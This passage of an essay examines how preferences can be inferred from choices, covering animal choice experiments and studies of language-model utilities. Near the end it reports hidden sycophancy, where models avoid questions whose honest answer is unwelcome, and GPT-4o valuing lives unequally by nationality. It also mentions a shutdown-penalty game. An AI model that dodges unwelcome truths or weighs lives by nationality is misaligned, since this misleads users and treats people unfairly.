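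Defenders of the interpretive view can object that the planner that always does the worst thing is not a serious alternative explanation. Dennett attributes to a system the desires that make its behaviour mostly rational, so nobody could always act against all their desires. A functionalist can say something similar, since a desire's role is partly to help bring about what is desired. This is a good reply to the reversed pair, but it doesn't settle whether drinking a particular cup of coffee was a mistake, which is usually the kind of thing we want to know.

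Assumptions about mistakes are easiest to justify for people, because we can draw on what we know of ourselves. We can safely assume that a hungry rat wants food, and use that to study its memory and learning. Assumptions developed for people and rats are likely to be least reliable for machines, whose errors may be quite unlike ours.

### Alice's poker hand

If two agents behave alike for different reasons, we could look inside them to tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if he has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, and her call fits two explanations whose rewards are exact opposites for this hand. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence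 as a sign that she will lose.

If Alice were a program, we could tell from her code which explanation is right. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. For a human Alice, we would more likely watch what she did when she knew Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that we would again be relying on our normative assumptions.

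Reading the code helps only if we know what its variables stand for. A variable named "chance of winning" could track the chance of losing, and then the first program would belong to the Alice who wants Bob to win. The parts of a brain or a neural network don't even have names. Gilg and colleagues' probe of Gemma was trained on the model's choices, so if Gemma made a systematic mistake in those choices, the probe would have learned to track the mistake too. Even so, evidence from the mechanism is easiest to get for machines, since researchers can do much less with a mink and less still with a person.

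### Asking the agent

Mr Smith could tell us what he thinks of his wife's chances. Or we could ask how he would bet if he knew that her chance of survival was one half. If he would still favour her survival by two to one, the imbalance comes from what money is worth to him, not from what he believes. No actual choice could show us this, because he can't choose what her chances are. Baccelli argues that every complete solution to the problem needs preferences that go beyond choices in this way. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) also describes the proposed solutions as relying on data well beyond choices.

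But giving an answer is also behaviour. Someone who says she prefers tea may be wrong about herself or saying what she thinks the questioner wants to hear, so we need assumptions about how she answers as well as how she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people say about their values, and that people fail to notice some of their own biases.

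What people say about their preferences can be wrong, but it is still useful evidence alongside their choices, because the two are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. A mink can't tell us what it prefers. A language model can answer any question about its preferences, but it learned to talk about preferences from people's writing, and would have learned to do so whether or not it had any.

### Where the preferences came from

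Armstrong and Mindermann also discuss treating human biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced, given their limited time and brainpower. If we knew those problems, we might be able to work out the planner and then the reward. They object that this assumes people want roughly what helped their ancestors to reproduce, which they think is certainly false. People's use of birth control supports their objection. What animals want now also differs from what helped their ancestors to reproduce.

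The history of a trained machine is often much better known, since its designers may have a record of every reward it received. But we can't tell from this record what the machine learned to pursue. If we always put the cheese on the left during training, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that likes turning left get the same rewards.

Selection and training act on behaviour, so they can favour an animal that wants to eat over one that wants to starve but is always mistaken about how to do it only if the two behave differently. They would behave differently if they became better at reasoning, because the first would find more food and the second would starve. A creature's history therefore gives us a reason to reject the reversed pair if its ancestors became better at getting what they wanted. History helps much less with the woman's coffee, because a habit of ignoring the next few hours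 can survive for a long time if it does little damage.

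## What choice experiments show about humans and other organisms

Inferring someone's preferences from their choices makes sense only if the choices fit some ranking. Economists, psychologists and biologists have tested whether they do in people, rats, birds and even a slime mould. They usually call a creature rational if its choices fit a ranking, but the biologist Alex Kacelnik pointed out in 2006 that the word has three meanings. Philosophers and psychologists call a choice rational if the chooser reached it by good reasoning. Economists call choices rational if they are consistent enough to maximize some utility function, however the chooser arrived at them. Biologists call behaviour rational if it tends to maximize fitness, which is roughly an animal's success in passing on its genes.

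A creature can be rational in one of these senses but not in the others. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* discusses an argument by Kacelnik and two colleagues that economic consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for behaviour to be biologically adaptive. For example, an animal may sometimes try a poorer source of food to check whether it has improved. Its choices can then look intransitive, even though checking benefits the animal.

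### Rats on a budget

In *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals*, Kagel, Battalio and colleagues (1975) treated animals as consumers. In experiments of this kind, a rat's income is a fixed number of lever presses. Each of two levers delivers a different drink, and the experimenters change a drink's price by changing how much of it a press delivers. Kagel and colleagues found that animals took more of a good when its price fell and less when its price rose. Large price changes for essential goods severely disrupted the animals' behaviour.

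Suppose a rat has 300 presses, each of which buys one unit of root beer or one unit of bitter quinine water, and it takes 200 units of root beer and 100 of quinine. The experimenter then raises the price of root beer to two presses a unit and lowers the price of quinine to half a press. The rat's old purchase now costs 200 × 2 + 100 × 0.5 = 450 presses, so the experimenter gives the rat 450 presses. Since the rat can still afford its old purchase, it would violate Samuelson's weak axiom if it switched to anything it could have afforded before. At these prices, it would do so by taking more than 200 units of root beer.

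The extra income matters because, without it, a rat could obey the axiom and still choose more of a drink after its price rose. If quinine water gives the most liquid per press, a rise in its price leaves the rat with fewer presses for root beer, so it may have to drink more quinine water to get enough liquid. In 1991, Raymond Battalio, John Kagel and Carl Kogut reported observing this in rats.

Hu (2021) notes that demand responds less to prices when income makes up for the price change, and that researchers have seen this in people, rats and capuchin monkeys. *Budget constraints affect male rats choices* (2015) confirms the effect in rats, but suggests that the budget may also change how much rats value one commodity relative to another. If so, a single utility function for the commodities would not describe the rats' choices.

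A rat with no preferences can also pass the test. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that consumers who choose at random will, on average, buy less of a good when its price rises, because they can afford less of it. Suppose the rat is equally likely to make any purchase that uses up its presses. At the old prices, it could buy between 0 and 300 units of root beer, averaging 150. At the new prices, the range is 0 to 225 and the average is 112.5. The rat will stay below 200 units, and so pass the test, about 89 per cent of the time (200/225).

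Stephen Bronars turned Becker's point into a measure in 1987. He simulated random choosers facing the same budgets as the real ones and calculated the share that violated the axiom. He called this share the test's power. The higher it is, the stronger the evidence that someone who passes was not choosing at random. In the example, the power is only 11 per cent.

### Tokens in two accounts

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a more demanding test to people from 1,182 Dutch households. Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide tokens between a blue account and a red one. A computer drew a new budget at random each time, so the price of blue tokens in terms of red ones kept changing.

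Suppose that in one round a participant can buy at most 100 blue tokens, 50 red ones, or a mixture, and she chooses 20 blue and 40 red. In another round she can buy at most 50 blue, 100 red, or a mixture, and she chooses 40 blue and 20 red. In each round, she could have bought her choice from the other round with 80 per cent of her budget. If more tokens are always better for her, no utility function fits both choices. Afriat's standard score measures how far we would have to shrink her budgets to remove the contradiction. Her score is 0.8, and a perfectly consistent person scores 1.

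Someone who picked points on these two budget lines at random would contradict herself only one time in nine. But 25 rounds contain 300 pairs of budgets, so a random chooser is very likely to contradict herself at least once.

Consistency scores varied a great deal. Choi and colleagues report that men, younger people, people with higher incomes and people with more education were more consistent. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. This is some evidence against the claim by Arkes and colleagues that incoherence does people little harm, although a correlation can't show that consistency made anyone richer.

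A low score doesn't show that someone lacks preferences, since people with low scores presumably want money as much as anyone else. A high score doesn't prove that a chooser has preferences, because a person who put every token in the blue account every time would score a perfect 1, and so would a machine that could do nothing else. Bronars's measure helps rule out random choice as the explanation for a high score, but it doesn't help rule out a fixed response.

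### Gambles in a circle

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce circular choices with these five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The students saw the prizes as numbers but the chances of winning only as black sectors on a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore small differences between the sectors and choose the bigger prize, but to notice the large difference between A and E and choose the better odds. He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who seemed to choose this way. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, and at the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles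 for money.

One student in Tversky's experiment chose gamble A over B 75 per cent of the time, B over C 80 per cent, C over D 95 per cent and D over E every time, but E over A 75 per cent of the time. Six of the eight students showed circular preferences of this kind. Another student explained that he took the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. He had a reason for each choice, so he was arguably rational in the philosophers' sense but not in the economists'. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

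Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that totals like these can hide orderly preferences that change over time. Suppose a drinker's ranking, from best to worst, is tea, coffee, water in the morning; coffee, water, tea at lunch; and water, tea, coffee in the evening. If we offer her each pair equally often at all three times, she will choose tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea, each two thirds of the time. Her total choices form a circle even though her preferences are never circular at any one time.

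Changing rankings can't explain every pattern. Any ranking with tea above coffee and coffee above water also has tea above water. So if her choices come from changing rankings, the proportion of times she chooses tea over coffee, plus the proportion for coffee over water, minus the proportion for tea over water, can't be more than 1. For this drinker it is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the highest value allowed. The student who always chose D over E also chose A over D 60 per cent of the time and A over E 25 per cent, which gives 0.60 + 1.00 − 0.25 = 1.35, above the limit.

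Regenwetter and colleagues found that this student was the only one of the eight who broke the limit by a statistically significant amount. When they repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened, using three sets of gambles, only one student broke it significantly, in two of the sets. In simulations, their test detected 76.6 per cent of choosers whose underlying choice probabilities broke the limit.

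The most recent reanalysis, *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), gives more support to Tversky. It combined his data with four replications. Of the 90 people with full data, 27 made choices that strongly supported a model that breaks the limit, although a more conventional analysis put the number at 18. Some of these people were in the sample because they had already made circular choices during screening.

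Tversky's explanation has held up less well than his finding. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people follow rules that ignore small differences. In most cases of circular choice, Ranyard and colleagues found more support for a rule that weighs the difference in odds against the difference in prizes. This rule can still produce circular choices if one large difference in odds counts for more than the small differences that make it up combined.

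So a minority of people probably have circular preferences, at least among gambles designed to produce them. It seems better to say that people can prefer one thing to another without ranking everything on offer than to say, as Davidson would have, that a circular ranking isn't a preference at all. The student who took D over E 20 times out of 20 surely preferred D to E, whatever happened with the other pairs.

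### Raisins in a tube

Gray jays collect and hide food for the winter. In a study published in 2001, the biologist Thomas Waite offered twelve wild jays in Ontario a choice between two wire tubes with raisins inside. The jays presumably saw going further into a tube as more dangerous. The options were one raisin 28 centimetres in, two raisins 42 centimetres in, and three raisins 56 centimetres in. Each jay chose 50 times between each pair of options.

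On average, the jays chose one raisin over two 71 per cent of the time and two over three 82 per cent of the time, and every jay had both preferences. If their preferences were transitive, they should also have chosen one raisin over three. They did so only 48 per cent of the time, and no jay significantly preferred the single raisin. Regenwetter and colleagues applied their stricter test to these data and found significant violations in four of the twelve birds, so the evidence for circular preferences is stronger for the jays than for Tversky's students.

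A simple rule would explain the pattern. Perhaps a jay takes the safer option unless the other has a lot more food, much as the students took the bigger prize unless the odds were a lot worse. But inconsistent choices can also be good for an animal. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) describes a model in which an animal that gets food as fast as possible still violates transitivity, because the options in front of it are a clue to what it will find next. Seeing three raisins might mean that food is plentiful, which would make a single raisin worth less. Waite built a model with a similar result, though he didn't claim that it explained his jays' choices.

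### A slime mould and a third food

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould, a single cell with no neurons that can spread over a surface in search of food. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* explains that each part of the cell pulses faster when it touches something attractive, such as food, and slower near something harmful, such as sunlight. Together, these changes make the whole cell flow toward the food.

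In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman reported an experiment in which they gave slime moulds foods that differed in quality and in how much light fell on them. The slime moulds' choices between pairs of foods were transitive. But they violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding a worse option shouldn't change the choice between the options already there. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, starved slime moulds chose the better of two foods much more often once a third food, worse than both, was also available. A utility function that gives each food a fixed number can't account for this.

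Many animals do something similar. In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, Shafir, Waite and Smith found that an extra option changed honeybees' and gray jays' preferences between the original two. Hemingway (2021) cites similar findings in frogs and fish, but notes that nobody understands well when the effect occurs. According to *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, colonies of *Temnothorax* ants choosing a nest are immune to it in some situations.

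On a behavioural definition, the slime mould has preferences. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on its abilities, similarly defines a decision as selecting among options because of features the organism can perceive, without assuming how it does so. A functionalist would ask whether anything in the cell combines with varied information and can be weighed against other motives. The slime mould's trade-off between food and light suggests at least a simple form of weighing. Consistency doesn't settle whether it has preferences, since some Harvard students failed a test of transitivity that the slime mould passed, and some ants pass a different test that it failed.

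### Hungry starlings

Some apparent inconsistency in animals may come from the experiments themselves. Experimenters can describe the options to people, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them, and this may leave it hungrier in one part of an experiment than in another. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, tested this with starlings. The birds chose between a large meal and a small one, and also trained with one of two inferior options, or decoys:

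| Option | Units of food | Wait in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Large meal | 5 | 10 |
| Small meal | 2 | 4 |
| Generous decoy | 5 | 20 |
| Meagre decoy | 1 | 4 |

There was a further gap of 60 seconds between feeding opportunities, so birds that trained with the generous decoy ended up much better fed. The experimenters left this difference uncorrected for six of the starlings. These birds tended to prefer the large meal more strongly when they had trained with the meagre decoy, and their choices across the two conditions violated consistency significantly. Another six got extra food to even out the difference, and their preferences did not change detectably.

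Two further results point to hunger as the cause. When Schuck-Paim and colleagues left out the decoys and changed only how much the birds ate, the birds' preferences shifted in the same direction. Having a decoy available at the moment of choice also made no significant difference to either group. With only six birds in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect of the decoy, but it shows that feeding alone can produce the pattern.

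Schuck-Paim and colleagues compare the starlings to someone who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee right after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Nobody would call her inconsistent, because her hunger changed between choices. If we describe the starlings' options as "a large meal when hungry" and "a large meal when well fed", their inconsistency disappears, as Thoma's did when her flatmate took her meeting into account.

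Redescribing the options can remove any inconsistency, as it did for the twitching robot. To guard against this, we could accept a new description only if there is independent evidence that the difference matters to the chooser. The starling experiment provided such evidence because Schuck-Paim and colleagues changed the birds' hunger directly. Treating "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is E" as different options would also make the choices of Tversky's students consistent, but the students gave no sign of caring about that difference, and they believed that their preferences were transitive without it.

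Hunger probably doesn't explain all the other results. Schuck-Paim and colleagues think it may explain an earlier finding about hummingbirds, but they don't claim it explains every inconsistency in animals' choices. Waite gave his jays the three pairs in every possible order, so differences in how much food they had already stored should have roughly cancelled out.

In other cases the birds' choices make sense only in light of their life in the wild. *Irrational choice and the value of information* reports that starlings preferred an option that came with an early signal of whether food was coming, although it gave them less food and they could do nothing with the signal. They had learned the odds, because when they could choose between the signals themselves, more than 80 per cent of the time they picked the one that guaranteed food over ones that meant an even chance. The proposed explanation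 is that a wild bird that learns early that a hunt will fail can give up and look elsewhere, so a preference for early news would be biologically rational in general, even though it left these birds with less food.

### What a mink will pay

The tests so far check whether choices fit a ranking. Animal welfare researchers also want to know how strong a preference is, which they measure by making the animal work for what it wants. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, gave 16 farm-raised mink a standard cage with doors to seven compartments. Their manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, lists a pool of water, a raised platform, a second nest, a tunnel, toys, new objects such as traffic cones, and an empty compartment for comparison. Each week they changed the weight the mink had to push to open the doors, from zero to 1.25 kilograms.

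They calculated four measures of value:

- Reservation price: the heaviest door a mink would push to reach a compartment.
- Total expenditure: the effort it spent on all its visits together.
- Consumer surplus: the area under a curve of visits against price, which economists use to estimate how much more a buyer would have been willing to pay.
- Elasticity of demand: how quickly visits drop off as the price rises.

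Suppose a mink visits the pool and the toys 20 times a day each when the doors weigh 0.25 kilograms. When the doors weigh 1 kilogram, it visits the pool 16 times and the toys 5 times. Elasticity is the slope of visits against door weight on logarithmic scales, which is log(16/20) / log 4 = −0.16 for the pool and log(5/20) / log 4 = −1 for the toys. The mink's demand for the pool is much less elastic, meaning that it keeps going there even when the door is heavy.

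In the real experiment, the pool came first on all four measures. This agreement is reassuring because each measure has weaknesses. Counting visits, for example, can understate how much a mink values a nest, since it may enter once and sleep there for hours. Marina von Keyserlingk and colleagues later used a weighted gate with dairy cows and reported in 2017 that the cows worked as hard to reach pasture as to reach fresh feed.

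Working to get something is better evidence of preference than choosing it when it takes no effort. A mink might wander into a pool for no particular reason, but it is unlikely to push a heavy door many times a day without one. Such work also shows the animal weighing one thing against another, which is part of the strict functional definition. But effort can't be compared directly between animals, because a strong mink may push a heavier door than a weak one without wanting the pool any more.

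Mason and colleagues concluded that caged mink suffer frustration. Scientific American's *How to Keep Mink Happy* went further, presenting the study as an assessment of the animals' subjective experiences. This step requires the assumption, stated in the manuscript, that pleasure plays a key role in motivating choice. One objection is that effort doesn't show feeling. Quinn's man with the radios might push a heavy door to reach one and get no pleasure from turning it on. A thermostat in a draught runs its heater twice as long to keep the room at the same temperature, so its demand for warmth is completely inelastic as long as the heater can keep up.

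The researchers did have some physiological evidence. They shut 14 mink out of one compartment at a time for a day, or withheld their food, and measured cortisol, a hormone linked to stress, in their urine. Cortisol rose by about 34 per cent when the mink lost the pool and 50 per cent when they lost food, but it did not rise when the researchers blocked the second nest or the empty compartment. But cortisol also helps to regulate metabolism, and it rose most in the mink that became most active when they lost the pool. The rise could reflect a vigorous search for water as well as distress.

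The door experiments show that mink want to swim and will work hard to do so. Someone could accept these results and still doubt that mink feel anything. To conclude that mink suffer when they can't swim, we also need reasons to think that wanting feels like something to them, such as similarities between their brains and ours.

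## What choice experiments show about language models

A language model can read a description of an option, whereas a starling has to learn by experience what each option offers. Experimenters can therefore ask models about outcomes they could never offer an animal, such as a fall in world poverty, and can repeat the question thousands of times. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models about 500 briefly described outcomes, including receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and told it to reply only with "A" or "B". Most later experiments copy this method or respond to it.

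### Three thousand dollars or a car

A model may pick one outcome seven times in ten and the other three times. A utility function with one fixed number per outcome can't describe this, because it predicts the same choice every time. Mazeika and colleagues instead used a model of choice that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. It gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. At each choice, the chooser in effect draws one utility from each curve and takes the outcome with the higher draw. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

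Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) )

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *z*.

Suppose a car has a mean utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and any sum of money has a standard deviation of 0.4. The bottom of the fraction is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The utilities in this table are invented, but the last column gives OpenAI's GPT-4o's actual answers in an example from Mazeika and colleagues:

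| Sum offered against a car | Mean utility of the money | *z* | Probability of taking the money | What GPT-4o did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0 | (0 − 1) / 0.5 = −2 | 2% | Took the car in both orders |
| $3,000 | 1 | (1 − 1) / 0.5 = 0 | 50% | Answered "A" in both orders |
| $10,000 | 2 | (2 − 1) / 0.5 = 2 | 98% | Took the money in both orders |

A computer adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted probabilities are close to how often the language model chose each outcome.

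The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Circular choices were also rarer in larger models, at less than 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest. If a model chose at random within each pair, a quarter of triples would be circular, because two of the eight possible sets of choices across three pairs are circular.

A good fit of this kind is more informative than the construction that fits a utility function to any behaviour, because the function is much shorter than the list of choices it predicts. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) applied the same method to GPT-5.1 with 144 teaching scenarios. A function with only 144 means and 144 standard deviations correctly predicted the favourite in 92.79 per cent of the 10,296 pairs. The scenarios probably made this easier. For each of 48 teaching principles, Autenrieth wrote one scenario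 that followed it, one that was neutral and one that went against it, so much of the ranking may just reflect GPT-5.1's ability to tell good teaching from bad.

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the utilities fit other kinds of choice. If $0 has a utility of −1 and $100 a utility of 1, an even chance of either should have a utility near 0. Larger models came closer to this than smaller ones. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

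### What a forced choice hides

A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't answer that it is indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues think GPT-4o expressed indifference by answering "A" both times for $3,000, and they count such cases as ties. This made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices across many models.

This is a plausible account of the car example, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o was indifferent. GPT-4o may instead have had no ranking of the two options, like the woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Adding a single dollar would help to distinguish indifference from the lack of a ranking, but the example jumps from $3,000 to $10,000, so GPT-4o's answers fit either. A forced choice turns every gap in a ranking into a tie or a preference, so it can't show whether the ranking is complete.

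The order of the options can also hide a model's preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found that when Meta's Llama 3.3 70B chose between two work tasks, it favoured whichever came first by odds of 257 to 1. The model is very unlikely to have been indifferent between nearly all the tasks, but with a bias this strong, its choices reveal very little about how it ranks them. Models that reasoned before answering usually had a much weaker bias.

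Forced choices can also make small differences look large. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated this rate by fitting a curve for each country, *a* ln *N* + *b*, to the utility of *N* lives. If *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. But if *a* is 0.1, a difference of only 0.23 in *b* gives the same rate. A ten-to-one rate can therefore mean that nationality has a large effect on the model's utilities or that the number of lives has a small effect.

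### The same question in other words

If a model's choices changed with every change of wording, they would reflect the wording rather than the model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the same choices in seven languages, with typing errors, with labels other than A and B, and in the middle of long software logs. The utilities estimated from the choices stayed highly correlated across these variations.

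Gu, Wang and Han (2025) seem to disagree. In *Alignment Revisited*, they conclude that a minor change in prompt format can often reverse a model's choice. They asked models about a general principle, then gave them particular cases. The probability that GPT-4.1 followed a given principle differed by an average of 37 percentage points between the general question and the particular cases.

Gu and colleagues' sample prompts change much more than the format. One asks whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. A later version describes a car that can spare five pedestrians by swerving into two other people. Someone can consistently accept the first trade and reject the second. Another prompt asks whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, then tells the model that it is Peter and must choose between Veronica and Flora. The first question is about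 what people in general do, so the answer is a belief, not a preference. Gu and colleagues give reason to doubt that a model's general statements predict its particular choices, but these examples don't show that format alone causes the mismatch.

### Seven steps up a ladder

A more demanding test is to improve an option and see whether the model still chooses it. If someone prefers a working generator to a kayak, she should also prefer an excellent generator to a kayak. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used a language model to write three worse and three better versions of each. They compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes, asking each question ten times with the options in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of the seven versions over one other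 outcome.

A curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next. Across 16 models and settings, an average of 59.5 per cent of curves passed. When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare two versions of the same outcome directly, the models picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time. So the models could usually identify the better version, but they didn't always choose it more often than the worse one when each was compared with something else.

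Six models took the test both with and without reasoning before they answered. The table also gives the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend:

| Model | Never falls, without reasoning | Never falls, with reasoning | Clear upward trend, without reasoning | Clear upward trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
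| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate for every model except GLM-4.5-Hybrid, and Ajayi and colleagues conclude that it makes models more coherent. But part of the gain may come from flat curves, which pass because they never fall. For all six models, fewer curves clearly rose with reasoning than without it (last two columns). With reasoning, at least 22 per cent of Opus 4.6's curves passed without a clear upward trend (80.1 − 58.0).

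A flat curve isn't necessarily a fault, since a model might choose saving a species over any generator, however good. But a program that always answered "A" would also produce only flat curves, because it would choose every version exactly half the time, and it would score 100 per cent on the test. The test can show that a model is inconsistent, but passing it is weak evidence that the model ranks anything.

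Chance can also make a model fail. Suppose a model's true probabilities of choosing the seven versions are 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 per cent. If its 20 answers for each version were independent, the measured curve would dip at least once about 60 per cent of the time, even though the true curve always rises. The real effect of chance was probably smaller, because Ajayi and colleagues used a setting that makes models give nearly the same answer each time they see the same prompt. They describe a way to check how many dips could be due to noise, but report no results from it. We therefore can't tell from the scores how much of the inconsistency is real.

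Models did worst on religion and personal freedom, and best on life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements about values in the text they learned from. That is a reasonable guess, but the test had only one set of seven versions about religion and three sets about personal freedom.

### Writing for a prize

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked in seven language models for effort similar to that of the mink, which pushed heavy doors to reach the pool. They first had each model choose between outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people of a certain religion, and fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held out of the fitting.

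Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese passages. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without knowing about the outcomes.

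| What differed between the prompts | Which side the table counts | Share of wins, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|
| A favoured or an unfavoured outcome | Favoured outcome | 51.2% |
| An urgent appeal to do well, or none | Urgent appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" at the task | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or no stated outcome | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 51.2 per cent figure runs from 48.7 to 53.6, so the favoured outcomes may have made no difference. Only 3,865 of the 8,400 comparisons produced a winner. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The results of the appeal to do well show that the models could write better and that the judges could notice the improvement.

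This is strong evidence that the rankings don't act as general incentives. It is weaker evidence that the models don't care about the outcomes, because they may not have believed that anyone would fund those outcomes. They may also have cared but worked as usual, as a translator might for every client even if she hopes that one client's charity will win. The appeal to do well doesn't rule this out, because it is close to an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions.

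Models did write worse when success would fund something harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. So a stated consequence can affect their work, at least when it is the kind that training has probably taught them to avoid. Zhou and Ackerman also cite an experiment by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice on donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. In both experiments, preferences seem to affect what a model agrees to or recommends more than how hard it works.

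### Doing the chosen task

In all the choices so far, a model's pick had no consequences for the model. Economists avoid this problem in experiments on people by paying out on some of the choices, as Tversky did when his students chose between gambles. Wang and colleagues gave the choices of 20 models a consequence by making each model start on the task it chose.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius, and three were creative, such as inventing metaphors. For the same amount of text, models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. This difference was larger in more capable models, although the trend could be due to chance among the nine models that didn't reason before answering.

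Wang and colleagues call this aversion to tedium. They argue that it probably doesn't come from a wish to save effort, because the models didn't avoid long creative tasks to the same degree. But a model trained to avoid mistakes might make the same choices, since every extra item in a list of temperatures is another chance to be wrong, while a metaphor has no single right answer. Comparing tedious tasks that nobody can get wrong with creative tasks that have right answers would help separate these explanations.

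In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Some were real questions from the website Quora. For the others, Wang and colleagues had a language model invent questions that would lead to the kind of essays models had written when told to write about anything they wanted. Most of those essays were contemplative pieces on subjects like memory and attention. Nearly every model preferred the invented "leisure" questions to every kind of real question.

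The word "leisure" suggests rest from work, which the experiment doesn't show. It does show that a tendency in free writing carries over to choices between questions, which is some evidence of a stable preference. A person who reads novels on holiday and also picks a novel from a shelf gives similar evidence of a preference for novels.

Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker might not want to hear. Other things being equal, they would choose such a question over one without this problem only about 14 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this hidden sycophancy, because the model avoids the subject instead of flattering the user. However, they used language models to label the questions, and these models often disagreed with each other.

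Making the models do the tasks they choose is better than asking about imaginary outcomes, but it may not give them the reason to choose carefully that it gives people. A person who will have to sort 160 words may find it dull or lose her evening to it. A model has a similar reason only if it already cares what it does, which is part of what the experiment is meant to find out. The choices still have a real effect, since they determine what the model writes next.

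Wang and colleagues describe a different approach by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, in which models play a game for points but face a penalty, such as being shut down, if they earn the maximum. This is closer to the experiments with weighted doors. The number of points a model gives up could show how strongly it prefers to avoid the penalty, as long as it treats the shutdown as more than a move in the game.

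### Do more capable models choose more coherently?

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models make more consistent choices, and Wang and colleagues agree. Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern. In their tests, GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. A Llama model with only 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) did about as well as GPT-5.4 did with reasoning.

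The results disagree mainly because the tests measure different things. Fitted utilities are counted as correct on a pair if they predict which option the model chooses more often, even if the predicted probability is far off. A seven-step curve fails if it dips anywhere, even by one answer in twenty. Suppose a model's curves dip at 8 per cent of the moves from one step to the next, independently of each other. About 61 per cent of the curves (0.92<sup>6</sup>) would pass, which is close to the average Ajayi and colleagues found. A ranking could still predict most of that model's choices.

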